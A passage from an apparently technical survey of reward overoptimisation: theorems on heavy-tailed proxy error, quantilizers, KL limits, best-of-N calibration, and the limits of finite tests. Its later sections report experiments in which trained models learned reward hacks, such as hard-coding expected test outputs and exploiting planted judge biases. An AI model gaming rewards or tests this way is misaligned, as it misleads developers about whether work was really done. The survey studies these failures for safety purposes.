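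t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1

Then E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V], the base policy's average.

For the proof, note that selection multiplies the probability of each value v of true reward by a factor proportional to P(X > t − v). Kwa and colleagues divide this by P(X > t) and split the values of V into four ranges, using a boundary h that grows slowly with t:

- Values below −h are rare to begin with, and selection makes them rarer.
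- Between −h and h, the factor is close to 1, so selection hardly changes the distribution.
- Between h and t − h, an output needs both V and X to be fairly large, which is much less likely than one extreme error.
- Above t − h, true reward almost reaches the threshold by itself, which is too rare to affect the average because V has such a light tail.

Almost all the remaining probability is in the range from −h to h, where V has nearly its original distribution.

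The condition on V's tail is strict. If both tails are power laws, V's tail index has to exceed X's by more than 1. Suppose both have a minimum of 1, X has index 3 and V has index 3.5. At a threshold of 10,000, only about 1% of the selected outputs passed because of high true reward. But those outputs have an average V of about 14,000, so the average V across all selected outputs is about 140 and keeps growing with the threshold. Selection therefore greatly raises average true reward, even though nearly every selected output passed the threshold because of high error. Theorem 5 applies best where true reward has a ceiling or a light tail, such as the correctness of an answer.

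The collapse in Theorem 5 is compatible with Taylor's guarantee. With a Pareto error of index 3 and a light-tailed V, a quantilizer that picks from the top millionth has an average error of about 150, far below the guarantee's limit of 1.5 million. Even so, true reward is almost back at its starting level.

Theorem 6 covers very light tails. It assumes that V has a finite mean but no upper limit, and that

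P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t → ∞

which holds for the Gaussian. Then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit. The proof picks any level c and compares outputs with V below c to outputs with V above c + 1. The second group needs at least one unit less error, and at high thresholds this makes its members far more likely to get through. The share of selected outputs with V below c therefore shrinks to nothing. Those that remain don't drag the average down much, because independence means that selection can only raise the average V within the group. So the overall average eventually exceeds c, and c can be any number.

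Exponential errors fall between the cases covered by the two theorems. If the error has mean 1/λ, one more unit of true reward makes an output e^λ times as likely to clear a high threshold, and this factor is the same for every high threshold. If V is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and the error has mean 1, the average true reward of the selected outputs approaches 1 as the threshold rises.

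### The calibration curve

Theorems 5 and 6 describe what happens at the limit, but a developer needs to know what happens at a particular q or N. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, answer this for best-of-N with a calibration curve:

C(u) = E[V | U is at quantile u of the base distribution]

So C(0.99) is the average true reward of outputs at the 99th percentile of proxy reward. The curve depends only on how the proxy ranks outputs.

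An output at quantile u wins a best-of-N contest if the other N − 1 outputs all rank lower, which has probability u^(N−1). Any of the N outputs could be the winner, so the expected true reward is

B(N) = ∫₀¹ C(u) · N · u^(N−1) du

The weight N · u^(N−1) moves towards the top of the ranking as N grows. At N = 64, nearly half of it lies above the 99th percentile. An evaluation that averages over all outputs could easily miss a fault there.

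A quantilizer gives equal weight to everything in the top fraction q:

E_πq[V] = (1/q) · ∫ C(u) du, with u running from 1 − q to 1

Subtracting the base average E[V] gives the quantilizer's gain. This gain equals the tail excess, a statistic that Gui and colleagues propose for deciding when best-of-N is at risk. If the top-scored 1% of outputs have a lower average true reward than outputs in general, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is worse than the base policy, and the tail excess measures how much worse.

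Suppose a language model's answers are right 50% of the time in the bottom 90% of scores, 90% of the time between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and 54% of the time in the top 1%. Overall, about 54% are right.

| Most that any output's probability can grow | Quantilizer: share right | Best-of-N: share right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times (q = 0.1, N = 10) | 86% | 73% |
| 100 times (q = 0.01, N = 100) | 54% | 67% |
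| 1,000 times (q = 0.001, N = 1,000) | 54% | 54% |

The quantilizer does better at the mild setting and loses its whole gain sooner. Best-of-N changes more gradually because it is equivalent to a quantilizer with a random cut-off. The second-best output sets the cut-off, and the winner is equally likely to be anywhere above it. The fraction above the cut-off averages 2/(N + 1), or about 2% for N = 100. Best-of-N can therefore do worse than the base policy only if a quantilizer does so at some q.

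The curve also determines when to stop selecting more strictly. Making q smaller raises a quantilizer's true reward as long as outputs at the cut-off are worse than the average output above it. For best-of-N, Gui and colleagues prove that B(N) can't change direction more often than C(u) does. If C(u) rises throughout, drawing more samples never hurts. If it rises and then falls, B(N) has a single peak, and a developer who stops at the first N where another sample doesn't help has found the best N.

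### Three kinds of error tail

Gui and colleagues then ask what the top of the calibration curve looks like when true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it. The answer depends on how steeply the error's probability density p falls at large values:

λ = limit of −(d/dx) log p(x) as x → ∞

At the very top of the ranking, average true reward approaches

E[V · e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)]

The reasoning is similar to that for Theorems 5 and 6. A high score could come from a good output with a large error or a bad output with a slightly larger error. Each extra unit of error that the second explanation requires makes it less likely by a factor of about e^λ.

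A Gaussian density falls more and more steeply, so λ is infinite, only the best outputs remain plausible, and C(u) approaches the highest possible true reward. A Laplace distribution, which is an exponential extended in both directions, has a finite, positive λ, and C(u) levels off between the base average and the maximum. For Student-t, Pareto and log-normal errors, λ is zero, so very high scores give no information about true reward and C(u) returns to the base average.

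The table shows this calculation for answers that are either right (V = 1) or wrong (V = 0), when the base policy is right half the time.

| Proxy reward | Gaussian error (standard deviation 1): chance right | Laplace error (scale 1): chance right | Student-t error (3 degrees of freedom): chance right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

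At a score of 2, the Student-t error looks slightly better than the Laplace error. The difference between them becomes clear only at higher scores, which is a problem for anyone with a small sample.

As optimisation increases, quantilizers and best-of-N both select only the highest-scored outputs, so their true reward approaches the same three limits. If true reward V is bounded, Theorem 5's condition on V's tail holds automatically, because V has no tail. If a power-law component of the error affects even one output in a billion, it eventually dominates the highest scores and brings true reward back to the base average.

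Gui and colleagues also identify which errors are safe at every level of optimisation. If the logarithm of the error's density is concave, as it is for the Gaussian and the Laplace, C(u) never falls, whatever the distribution of true reward. For any other error density they consider, C(u) falls somewhere for at least one true reward distribution with only two possible values. Both results assume that the error is independent of true reward. If the error's spread depends on true reward, even Gaussian error can leave best-of-N worse than the base policy.

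Developers can fix a heavy tail by squashing the proxy reward into a fixed range. This prevents the failure in Theorem 1 but doesn't change C(u), because the ranking stays the same. Any method that optimises hard enough to choose only from the very top of the ranking, including a KL-penalised policy with β close to zero, will still return to the base average.

### What each limit needs to bound the error

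A stricter limit on the policy can keep the average error bounded even when the error has a heavier tail. A limit on KL divergence guarantees a bound only if the error X has a finite exponential moment, meaning that E[e^(sX)] is finite for some s > 0, which rules out every error with a heavy upper tail. A limit on chi-squared divergence requires only a finite variance, and a quantilizer requires only a finite mean. For a Pareto error, the tail index must be above 2 for chi-squared and above 1 for a quantilizer.

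A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats, and a chi-squared divergence of 99. The table shows how high a policy's average error could go if the corresponding divergence were limited to one of these values.

| Error under the base policy | KL at most 4.6 nats | Chi-squared at most 99 | No output more than 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1) | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
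| Exponential (mean 1) | 7.6 | 5.9 | 5.6 |
| Pareto (minimum 1, index 3) | no bound | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Pareto (minimum 1, index 1.5) | no bound | no bound | 65 |

For the Gaussian, the three limits perform about equally well. For the Pareto with index 3, the KL limit gives no protection, while the chi-squared limit holds average error to 8.8 and the cap on probabilities holds it to 7. These figures assume that the developer knows the error's whole distribution. A developer who knows only that its mean is 1.5 has to rely on Taylor's guarantee, which gives a bound of 150.

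A finite mean is roughly the minimum requirement. If the error's positive part has an infinite mean, the base policy's expected error is already infinite or undefined, so there is no trusted starting point to stay close to.

The methods also fail differently. A KL penalty can fail at any fixed strength if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. With a quantilizer, the average error stays bounded while q is fixed. True reward falls back to the base average only if the developer keeps lowering q, for instance because the proxy scores keep improving.

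## Proofs for error that depends on true reward

Theorems 4, 5 and 6, and the limits for Gaussian, Laplace and Student-t errors, assume that error is independent of true reward. If error depends on true reward, true reward can fall to the base level or below it even when every error is Gaussian. Seeing such a fall in a test therefore does not prove that the error has a heavy tail.

### A counterexample with Gaussian error

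Thomas and Kwa (2023) gave early versions of Theorems 5 and 6 in the forum post *When Is Goodhart Catastrophic?*. In the discussion of the post, one of them suggested that a weaker condition than independence might be enough to keep true reward safe, namely that the error is light-tailed at every level of true reward. A counterexample soon followed, and Kwa and colleagues repeat it in their paper.

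Let V be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A rater who recognises very good and very bad answers but guesses about mediocre ones would make errors roughly like this. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of V, so it is uncorrelated with V.

If we keep only the outputs with U of at least 10, practically all of them are mediocre. An output can reach this threshold by having V above 10, but that happens less than once in 10²³ outputs. A mediocre output with an error of about 10 also reaches it, and that happens about four times in ten million.

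Kwa and colleagues give the limit of average true reward as 0, but it is actually 1. Within the mediocre range the error is independent of V, so by the same reasoning as in Theorem 6 the selected outputs concentrate at the top of that range. The example still refutes the suggestion that light tails guarantee unlimited true reward, but it doesn't show catastrophic Goodhart, because 1 is above the base average of 0. Making the error non-zero only when V lies between −1 and 0 repairs the example, because the limit is then 0.

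| Threshold | Average V, independent error with variance 4 | Average V, error only for V from −1 to 1 | Average V, error only for V from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.32 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.57 | −0.28 |
| 50 | 10 | 0.91 | −0.08 |
| Limit | infinite | 1 | 0 |

In the last column, about one output in four passes the threshold of 1, and one in 200 passes the threshold of 4. An experimenter who tried both thresholds would see true reward rise well above the base level and then fall below it, and might well blame the fall on a heavy tail.

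The independent error in the table is larger overall, since it affects every output, yet it does no lasting damage. Thomas and Kwa found this worrying because it holds only when excellent outputs receive overestimates as large as mediocre ones do. If the scores of excellent outputs become more accurate, selection stops finding those outputs.

### Correlation and spread

Correlation between error and true reward is often less harmful than it sounds. Majka and El-Mhamdi study the case where V and X are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Write a for the variance of V, b for the variance of X and c for their covariance. Among outputs that score above a high threshold t, average true reward is then about

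t · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If V has the larger variance, a + c is positive for every possible correlation, so true reward grows without limit. If X has the larger variance, a strong negative correlation can make a + c negative, as in the earlier example of X = −2V. In the jointly Gaussian case, knowing V changes the average error but not its spread, while the reverse holds in the counterexample above.

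Majka and El-Mhamdi also give an example with heavy-tailed error, in which true reward is exponential with mean 1 and the error is a Pareto that tends to be larger when true reward is low. As the threshold rises, average true reward falls to zero, the lowest value it can take. It falls faster when the tail is lighter. For a Pareto with minimum 1, the average at a threshold of 100 is about 0.001 if the tail index is 1.5, and about 0.000001 if it is 3.

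That comparison uses a fixed threshold, though, and a score above 100 is much rarer with the lighter tail. When q is small, the top-scored fraction q has an average true reward of about q, whatever the tail index. The index hardly matters here for a designer who chooses q or N, because the collapse comes entirely from the dependence between error and true reward.

### When error is widest at low true reward

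Gui and colleagues assume that true reward v is bounded and that the error is Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation σ(v) that varies continuously with v and is largest at a single level of v. They prove that the true reward of the output best-of-N selects converges to that level as N grows. If the level is below the base average, best-of-N eventually does worse than picking an output at random.

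To see why, take the log-likelihood of a score s for an output with true reward v, which is −(s − v)²/(2σ(v)²) − log σ(v) plus a constant. Expanding the square gives

−s²/(2σ(v)²) + s·v/σ(v)² − v²/(2σ(v)²) − log σ(v) + constant

True reward affects the s² term only through the spread of the error. The reward v itself first appears in the s·v term, which grows only in proportion to s. If the spread is the same everywhere, the s² term cancels when we compare outputs, so the s·v term favours those with the highest true reward. If the spread varies with true reward, the s² term favours the reward level with the widest error, and at high enough scores it outweighs the other terms.

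For example, suppose half of all answers are right (V = 1) and their errors have standard deviation 1. The other half are wrong (V = 0) and their errors have standard deviation 1.5. The log of the odds that an answer with score s is right is then

s − 0.28·s² − 0.09

| Score | Contribution of reward | Contribution of spread | Chance right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | −1.1 | 69% |
| 4 | +4 | −4.4 | 37% |
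| 6 | +6 | −10 | 2% |
| 10 | +10 | −27.8 | about 2 in 100 million |

In the example, where every error is Gaussian, best-of-N is right 61% of the time at N = 2, 65% at N = 5 and 63% at N = 10. The rate then falls to 45% at N = 100 and 21% at N = 1,000, and it approaches zero as N grows.

Errors that grow with the size of the true reward V have the same effect. Gui and colleagues consider a proxy equal to V(1 + ε), where ε is Gaussian noise, so the spread of the error is proportional to |V|. If the worst possible output has V = −2 and the best has V = 1, the worst outputs get the noisiest scores, and the true reward of the best-of-N output converges to −2 as N grows. Their simulations with unequal error spread show the same kind of reversal at finite N.

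### The rule for right-or-wrong tasks

When answers are simply right or wrong, we don't need to assume anything about how the error arises. Let p₁(s) be the probability density of score s among right answers and p₀(s) the density among wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds of being right at score s = base odds × p₁(s)/p₀(s)

Accuracy at the top of the ranking depends on the limit of this ratio as s grows. If the ratio goes to infinity, the top answers are all correct, and if it goes to zero, they are all wrong. If it goes to 1, accuracy returns to the base level. Any other finite, positive limit gives some other accuracy between 0 and 100%.

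The class of answers with the heavier upper score tail fills the top of the ranking. According to Gui and colleagues, the shape of the tail matters most, so wrong answers with exponential tails eventually outrank right answers with Gaussian tails, however much higher the right answers score on average. If the shapes match, the class with the wider spread fills the top ranks. The difference in average score matters only if both shape and spread match.

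By the same rule, a heavy tail can improve accuracy. If the scores of right answers have a power-law tail and those of wrong answers are Gaussian, best-of-N approaches 100% accuracy as N grows. Measuring the tail of all scores together can't show whether a heavy tail comes from the right answers or the wrong ones.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach the same rule by another route. They treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scored right answer and the highest-scored wrong one, and use the theory of extreme values to work out which wins. For Gaussian scores, the two maxima draw level at about

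N = exp( (μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀ − σ₁)²) )

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of right answers, and μ₀ and σ₀ those of wrong ones. In the example above this gives e², or about 7. Yano and colleagues present the formula as a rough scale and not as the exact best N.

They also show that going from one sample to two helps exactly when a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. At large N, the result depends on the tails instead. The proxy in the example ranks a right answer above a wrong one 71% of the time, yet best-of-1,000 is wrong in almost four cases out of five. Conversely, a proxy that does worse than chance on pairs can still improve best-of-N at large N if right answers have the heavier tail.

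In a right-or-wrong task, accuracy settles at exactly the base level only if the ratio of densities goes to 1. Independent heavy-tailed error makes this happen. With Gaussian scores, it happens only if right and wrong answers have identical score distributions, in which case the proxy was useless from the start. A real test stops at some finite N and can't observe this limit, so it needs built-in controls to tell dependence from tail shape. In the example, accuracy falls past 50% somewhere between N = 10 and N = 100 on its way to zero, and an experimenter who stopped there would report a return to the base level.

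### The dispute over independence

Several readers of the original forum posts thought the real problem was error that depends on true reward. One reply to Thomas and Kwa pointed out that a smile on a human-looking face normally indicates a happy human, but indicates nothing in a world where lifelike dummies far outnumber people. Similarly, an expert can usually judge a plan for making AI safe, but perhaps not if the plan contains superhumanly clever manipulation. In both cases, unlike with independent noise, the proxy is accurate in the circumstances that led people to choose it and fails in the unusual ones that optimisation leads to.

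The post advises having either a reason to expect light-tailed errors or an explanation of why dependence, or the way training works, would help. Another reader argued that only the second half of this advice means anything, because independence is so unlikely. The counterexample with Gaussian error supports this argument, since it shows that light tails aren't enough without some knowledge of the dependence.

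Another objection was that writing the proxy as V + X suggests that true reward is present in the proxy everywhere, with some noise added, when the proxy may have nothing to do with true reward outside familiar cases. Thomas and Kwa replied that X = U − V is a choice of notation, but accepted that it may not be a natural way to divide the proxy.

Defining the error X as proxy reward U minus true reward V is harmless as notation, but it can make independence between X and V look more natural than it is. Suppose U and V are independent Gaussians with standard deviation 1. Then X is also Gaussian, and its correlation with V is −0.71 because V was subtracted to get it. Selecting for high U leaves average true reward at the base level, however hard we select. If U tracks V on ordinary outputs but is unrelated to it on the strange ones that score highest, average true reward will first rise as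 selection strengthens, then move to the average for strange outputs, which could be anything.

Thomas and Kwa defended the assumption that error is independent of true reward as a toy model. Some features of a plan, such as a solution to a known problem, raise both its rating and its quality. Others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, raise only the rating. Error is independent of true reward if the two kinds of feature vary separately. If they compete for limited space or effort, a plan with more of the second kind will have less of the first, and large errors will tend to come with low true reward.

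Thomas and Kwa also said they wanted to show that optimisation can fail even when error is independent of true reward. They agreed that failures in which the proxy diverges from the goal in extreme cases are probably more important overall, but other researchers had already modelled those. This seems a fair defence of the theorems as mathematics, but it means a developer can't use Theorems 5 and 6 to predict how a particular reward model will behave. Theorems 1 to 3 and the quantilizer guarantee don't assume independence, so the objection doesn't affect them.

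Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising small reward models eventually lowers true reward, as measured by a larger reward model. Kwa and colleagues think this happens because error and true reward are dependent. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, and independent light-tailed error should not cause a lasting fall. In their view, optimising for high error may activate features in the reward model that are bad by the true standard. They suggest looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences, so that very high scores would not come with low quality.

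They mention two other explanations. A better search might find heavy tails in the reward models they examined, or the OpenAI reward models that Gao and colleagues used might have heavy-tailed error while the open models don't. Both are hard to dismiss because nobody in this argument measured both the tail and the over-optimisation on the same reward model.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of U, but the theorem concerns the tail of X. U can be light-tailed while V and X are both heavy-tailed, although they consider this unusual. Huge overestimates would have to coincide with hugely negative true rewards and cancel them out, which would be an extreme form of dependence. So if a reward model really is light-tailed and optimising it still permanently loses true reward, that suggests the error depends on true reward, whether X is light-tailed or heavy-tailed.

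## Proofs about what a finite test can rule out

A best-of-N test measures true reward only up to the largest N tried. If true reward starts to fall only at a much larger N, the test results will look almost the same as if it never fell. Gui and colleagues prove a limit on how much the results can differ between these two cases.

### The bound on hidden defects

Suppose two calibration curves agree everywhere except in the top fraction δ of scores. Write B(N) and B′(N) for the true reward that best-of-N gets under each, and R for the difference between the highest and lowest possible true reward. Then

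|B(N) − B′(N)| ≤ R · (1 − (1 − δ)^N) ≤ R · N · δ

Each of the N outputs scores below the top fraction with probability 1 − δ, so all N do with probability (1 − δ)^N. In that case the winner is in the region where the two curves agree. Otherwise the winner's average true reward under the two curves differs by at most R, which gives the first inequality. The second holds because the chance that at least one of N outputs lands in the top fraction is at most N times the chance for each. If the curves differ by the full range R throughout the top fraction, the first inequality becomes an equality, so no tighter bound holds without further assumptions.

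The same bound applies to a reward model that mis-scores a fraction δ of outputs, wherever those outputs rank. Given the same N outputs, the faulty model and a corrected one can pick different winners only if at least one of the N is mis-scored.

The table shows the largest possible effect when the reward model mis-scores one output in 100,000.

| N | Largest change in average true reward, as a share of the range |
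|---|---|
| 512 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

On a test of 500 questions, the standard error of measured accuracy is about 2 percentage points, so a change of 0.5 points would go unnoticed.

This is good news for a developer who plans to deploy best-of-512, because a defect too rare to affect the test is also too rare to do much harm in use. That reassurance may not hold if the developer later optimises harder than in the test, or in a different way. A quantilizer with q = 1/512 has the same limit of 0.5%, but a KL penalty offers no such protection. Best-of-512 has a KL divergence of 5.2 nats from the base policy, and a policy trained under a cap of 5.2 nats could produce the mis-scored outputs just over half the time. A clean best-of-512 result therefore provides little evidence about KL-limited training, even at the same divergence.

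Experimenters often draw a fixed pool of outputs for each question and use it to calculate best-of-N for every N up to the pool's size. Gui and colleagues prove that a curve measured this way can turn down only if average true reward falls between some rank in the pool and the next. An experimenter who sees a fall can therefore look up which ranks caused it, but the pool contains no information about N larger than its size.

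### Rare heavy-tailed errors

Suppose a small fraction η of errors come from a power-law distribution, the rest are Gaussian, and neither kind depends on true reward. However small η is, power-law errors produce almost all the scores above a high enough threshold, because far enough into the tail the Gaussian density is much smaller than η times the power-law density. Average true reward at the very top of the ranking therefore returns to the base average, as it does when every error comes from a power law.

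For example, let half of all answers be right (V = 1) and half wrong (V = 0). Reward errors are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, except that one in 100,000 comes from a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom.

| Score | Chance right, all errors Gaussian | Chance right, with rare Student-t errors | How often a higher score turns up in the mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.9% | 98.9% | 1 in 62,000 |
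| 6 | 99.6% | 98.2% | 1 in 5 million |
| 7 | 99.8% | 69% | 1 in 26 million |
| 10 | 99.99% | 60% | 1 in 80 million |
| 100 | almost 100% | 51% | 1 in 90 billion |

Someone with 60,000 scored answers would find the two reward models practically identical.

### No test up to a given N is enough

As a corollary, suppose a finite test measures best-of-N results only up to some largest N, called K. For any K and any tolerance γ, there is a second calibration curve whose best-of-N results stay within γ of the first curve's for every N up to K, but eventually return to the second curve's base average as N grows.

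To construct it, take the first curve and replace its top fraction δ = γ/(K·R) with a flat stretch, at the average level of everything below. By the bound on hidden defects, this changes B(N) by at most γ as long as N is no larger than K. As N grows further, the winner almost always comes from the flat stretch, so B(N) returns to the base average. (Gui and colleagues state the corollary with this construction but prove it using rare heavy-tailed errors. That proof covers only errors that are independent of true reward, while the flat stretch works for any bounded calibration curve.)

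The flat stretch could equally be at the lowest possible true reward, in which case best-of-N ends with the worst outputs. It could also be at the highest, so a test that finds true reward falling can't prove that it will keep falling.

Gui and colleagues respond by recommending that developers examine how fast the error's tail shrinks, instead of extrapolating a rising best-of-N curve. This is sensible, but the same problem applies to the tail. In the example above, a sample of 60,000 would show a Gaussian tail up to its highest scores. A guarantee for every N has to assume something about unsampled scores, for instance that the error is independent of true reward and has a log-concave density.

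### How soon the fall appears

These results allow a fall to begin arbitrarily late. If all the errors come from one heavy-tailed distribution, it usually begins much sooner.

Take Student-t error with ν degrees of freedom, which has tail index ν, and a bounded true reward independent of it. At a high score s, the logarithm of the error density falls at a rate of about (ν + 1)/s. When this rate is small, average true reward at that score is above the base average by about the rate times the variance of V. The winner of a best-of-N contest has a score that grows like N^(1/ν), so the remaining gain shrinks like N^(−1/ν). More exactly,

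B(N) − E[V] ≈ (ν + 1) · Γ(1 + 1/ν) · Var(V) / s_N

where s_N is the value that one error in N exceeds. The gamma function Γ accounts for the winner's score varying from one contest to the next, and for ν = 3 this factor is 0.89.

With ν = 3 and answers that are right half the time, accuracy peaks at about 72% when N is 11. It falls to 66% at N = 100, 58% at 1,000, 54% at 10,000 and 52% at 100,000.

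The peak comes from a change in the shape of the Student-t density. Near the centre, the density looks like a Gaussian, and higher scores are good evidence of higher true reward. Beyond √ν times the error's scale, its logarithm starts to flatten, and higher scores become weaker evidence. The best N is therefore roughly the number of draws needed to get one error beyond that point. Gui and colleagues compared this estimate with exact calculations for right-or-wrong answers, and the best N was 5, 11 and 22 to 24 for ν = 1, 3 and 5. Changing the error's scale from 1 to 3 hardly changed the best N, though it does change the peak's height.

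| Degrees of freedom ν | Estimated best N | Exact best N | Increase in N that halves the remaining gain, far past the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 times |
| 3 | 11 | 11 | 8 times |
| 5 | 26 | 22 to 24 | 32 times |
| 10 | about 200 | – | about 1,000 times |
| 30 | about 330,000 | – | about a billion times |

A test up to N = 512 should reveal the fall for ν = 3 but miss it for ν = 30, and simulations confirm this. Missing it matters less for ν = 30, because the return to the base average is so slow that nobody will draw enough samples to see it. The rare Student-t errors in the earlier example are more worrying, because a small test won't detect them, but accuracy drops from 98% to 69% between a score of 6 and a score of 7.

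True reward also falls back to the base level slowly when the error's tails are heavy but lighter than any power law. For an error density proportional to e^(−√|x|), the remaining gain in true reward shrinks like 1/log N, so it halves between N = 1,000 and N = 1,000,000. Zhang and colleagues prove that under such tails the proxy reward of best-of-N grows no faster than a power of log N, and conclude that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart. But their theorem bounds only proxy reward, so it doesn't show that true reward stays above the base level.

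### Whether a learner reaches the tail

The policies in Theorem 1 rely on outputs that training may never sample. With the Pareto tail of index 3, an error above 10,000 occurs about once in 10¹² base samples. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems, with 19.3 million sampled answers in all. That many draws from the Pareto would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of including an error above 10,000, and the largest error would typically be about 300.

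Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a limit of this kind. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio π(x)/π0(x) for the best policy π under a KL penalty, and it roughly equals the number of base samples needed before a high reward appears by chance. For a simple class of models with bounded rewards, any learning algorithm needs at least about

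min( coverage coefficient, e^(R_max/β) )

samples in the worst case, where R_max is the highest possible reward. Cleverer exploration can reduce the number of outputs that someone has to score, but not the number that the algorithm has to sample.

The coverage coefficient is the same ratio that a quantilizer caps at 1/q. In the example for Theorem 1, the new policy makes some outputs a billion times as likely, so finding that policy could take a billion samples or more. In practice, a limited number of samples may therefore protect against isolated huge errors where the KL penalty doesn't.

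This protection disappears if smaller errors lead the learner towards larger ones. Kwa and colleagues trained a small language model on a proxy whose error grew steeply with the number of times the word "the" appeared in an answer. If one word in 20 is normally "the", a 256-word answer would contain 200 of them less than once in 10²⁰⁰ attempts, so the base policy would never write one. But each extra "the" raised the score, so the model could learn from answers it did sample, and its proxy reward eventually passed a billion. To predict whether training will reach an error, a developer therefore needs to know both how often the base policy makes it and whether a path of gradually rising scores leads to it.

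*Reward hacking indicators*, from the nonprofit AI research group EleutherAI, suggests that a training run is very unlikely to produce a reward hacker if hacks are so rare that the whole run would almost never include one. This seems right for isolated hacks, but the base rate is hard to estimate when it is tiny. One can sample from a model that hacks more often and correct for the difference, but this sample can miss most hacks because so many different texts count as one. The estimated rate would then usually be too low.

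Even a known starting rate of hacking doesn't determine when hacking takes over. Deng and colleagues measured the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers were hacks. Some policies that began with more hacking reached this point later than policies that began with less. Drawing more answers per problem could make it happen earlier, probably because the learner then finds rare hacks sooner. In one environment, incorrect programs that happened to pass the visible tests were common at first, but programs that hard-coded the expected outputs eventually dominated, despite starting out much rarer.

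Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in an AI judge, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. The trained model began to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. It never did in the other two, which the researchers attribute to the rewarded behaviour being rare. If they had stopped at step 400, four of the eight settings would have shown no exploitation. The model generally found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. Because the bonus had a fixed size, the experiment shows how long discovery can take but not what happens afterwards when reward error is heavy-tailed.

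The starting rate also depends on earlier training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that some models that at first resisted an exploit were fine-tuned on examples containing hacks and then began to use the exploit in reinforcement learning. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models learned to hack coding problems very slowly unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for hacks. A run in which one model doesn't hack is therefore weak evidence that another model won't, even if the reward is the same.

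### Heavy tails on a finite set of outputs

There are finitely many possible outputs, so real scores have a maximum. If M is the difference between the highest and lowest scores, a policy with KL divergence D can raise its average proxy reward by at most M · √(D/2). Proxy reward therefore can't grow without limit, and Theorem 1 fails for small enough D.

Whether this helps depends on the size of M. If we cut off the Pareto with index 3 at a score of 100, raising the average by 15 requires nearly 2 nats. If we cut it off at a million instead, the policy from the worked example still gains almost 15 with 0.02 nats.

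Capping the error reverses the outcome of best-of-N as N goes to infinity. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and the reward adds an independent Pareto error that can't exceed 10,000. Only a right answer can then score above 10,000, so accuracy eventually rises to 100%. But such a score occurs only about once in 7 × 10¹⁵ outputs. At N = 1 billion, accuracy would still be within about 0.1 percentage points of the base level, as it would be without the cap.

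The bound on hidden defects explains why the maximum makes so little difference. Cutting off the tail changes only the few outputs above the cut-off. If these are a fraction δ of all outputs, best-of-N changes by at most R · N · δ. A reward can therefore count as heavy-tailed at every N that a developer will use, even though its true limit is different. Finding the maximum isn't feasible for a language model, since Kwa and colleagues estimate that there are more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible token sequences.

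## Experiments in which the reward error is set by the experimenter

An experimenter who writes both the proxy reward and the true reward knows the exact error on every output. The choice of error determines which failures the experiment can show. Most early designs used errors with a small upper bound, because their designers wanted to know whether agents exploit a false reward at all. Later work used heavy-tailed errors, in simulations of best-of-N and in a few experiments that trained language models.

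### Errors with a low ceiling

The 5×5 gridworld of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, described earlier, has one false tile (displayed reward 1, true reward 0) and one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9, with all others worth 0.1. The researchers ran three kinds of agent for a million steps each, 100 times over:

- Q-learning estimates the long-run reward of each move and takes the best one, apart from a random move 10% of the time.
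- The softmax agent takes better-looking moves more often but gives every move some chance.
- The quantilizing agent explores at random until it has visited every tile. It then picks at random among the tiles that display at least a threshold reward, and stays there.

The table gives the average displayed and true rewards. Its last row is a plain average over the 25 tiles, which can serve as the base level.

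| Agent | 1 goal: displayed | 1 goal: true | 2 goals: displayed | 2 goals: true | 4 goals: displayed | 4 goals: true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.921 | 0.031 | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.671 | 0.074 | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilizer, threshold 0.5 | 0.943 | 0.133 | 0.931 | 0.621 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
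| Quantilizer, threshold 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 | 0.944 | 0.504 | 0.915 | 0.765 |
| Tile chosen at random | 0.168 | 0.128 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.264 | 0.224 |

Q-learning and softmax collapsed, ending below the base level in all three grids. The only false reward is on the tile with the lowest true reward, so the collapse came from an extreme case of error that depends on true reward, not from a heavy tail.

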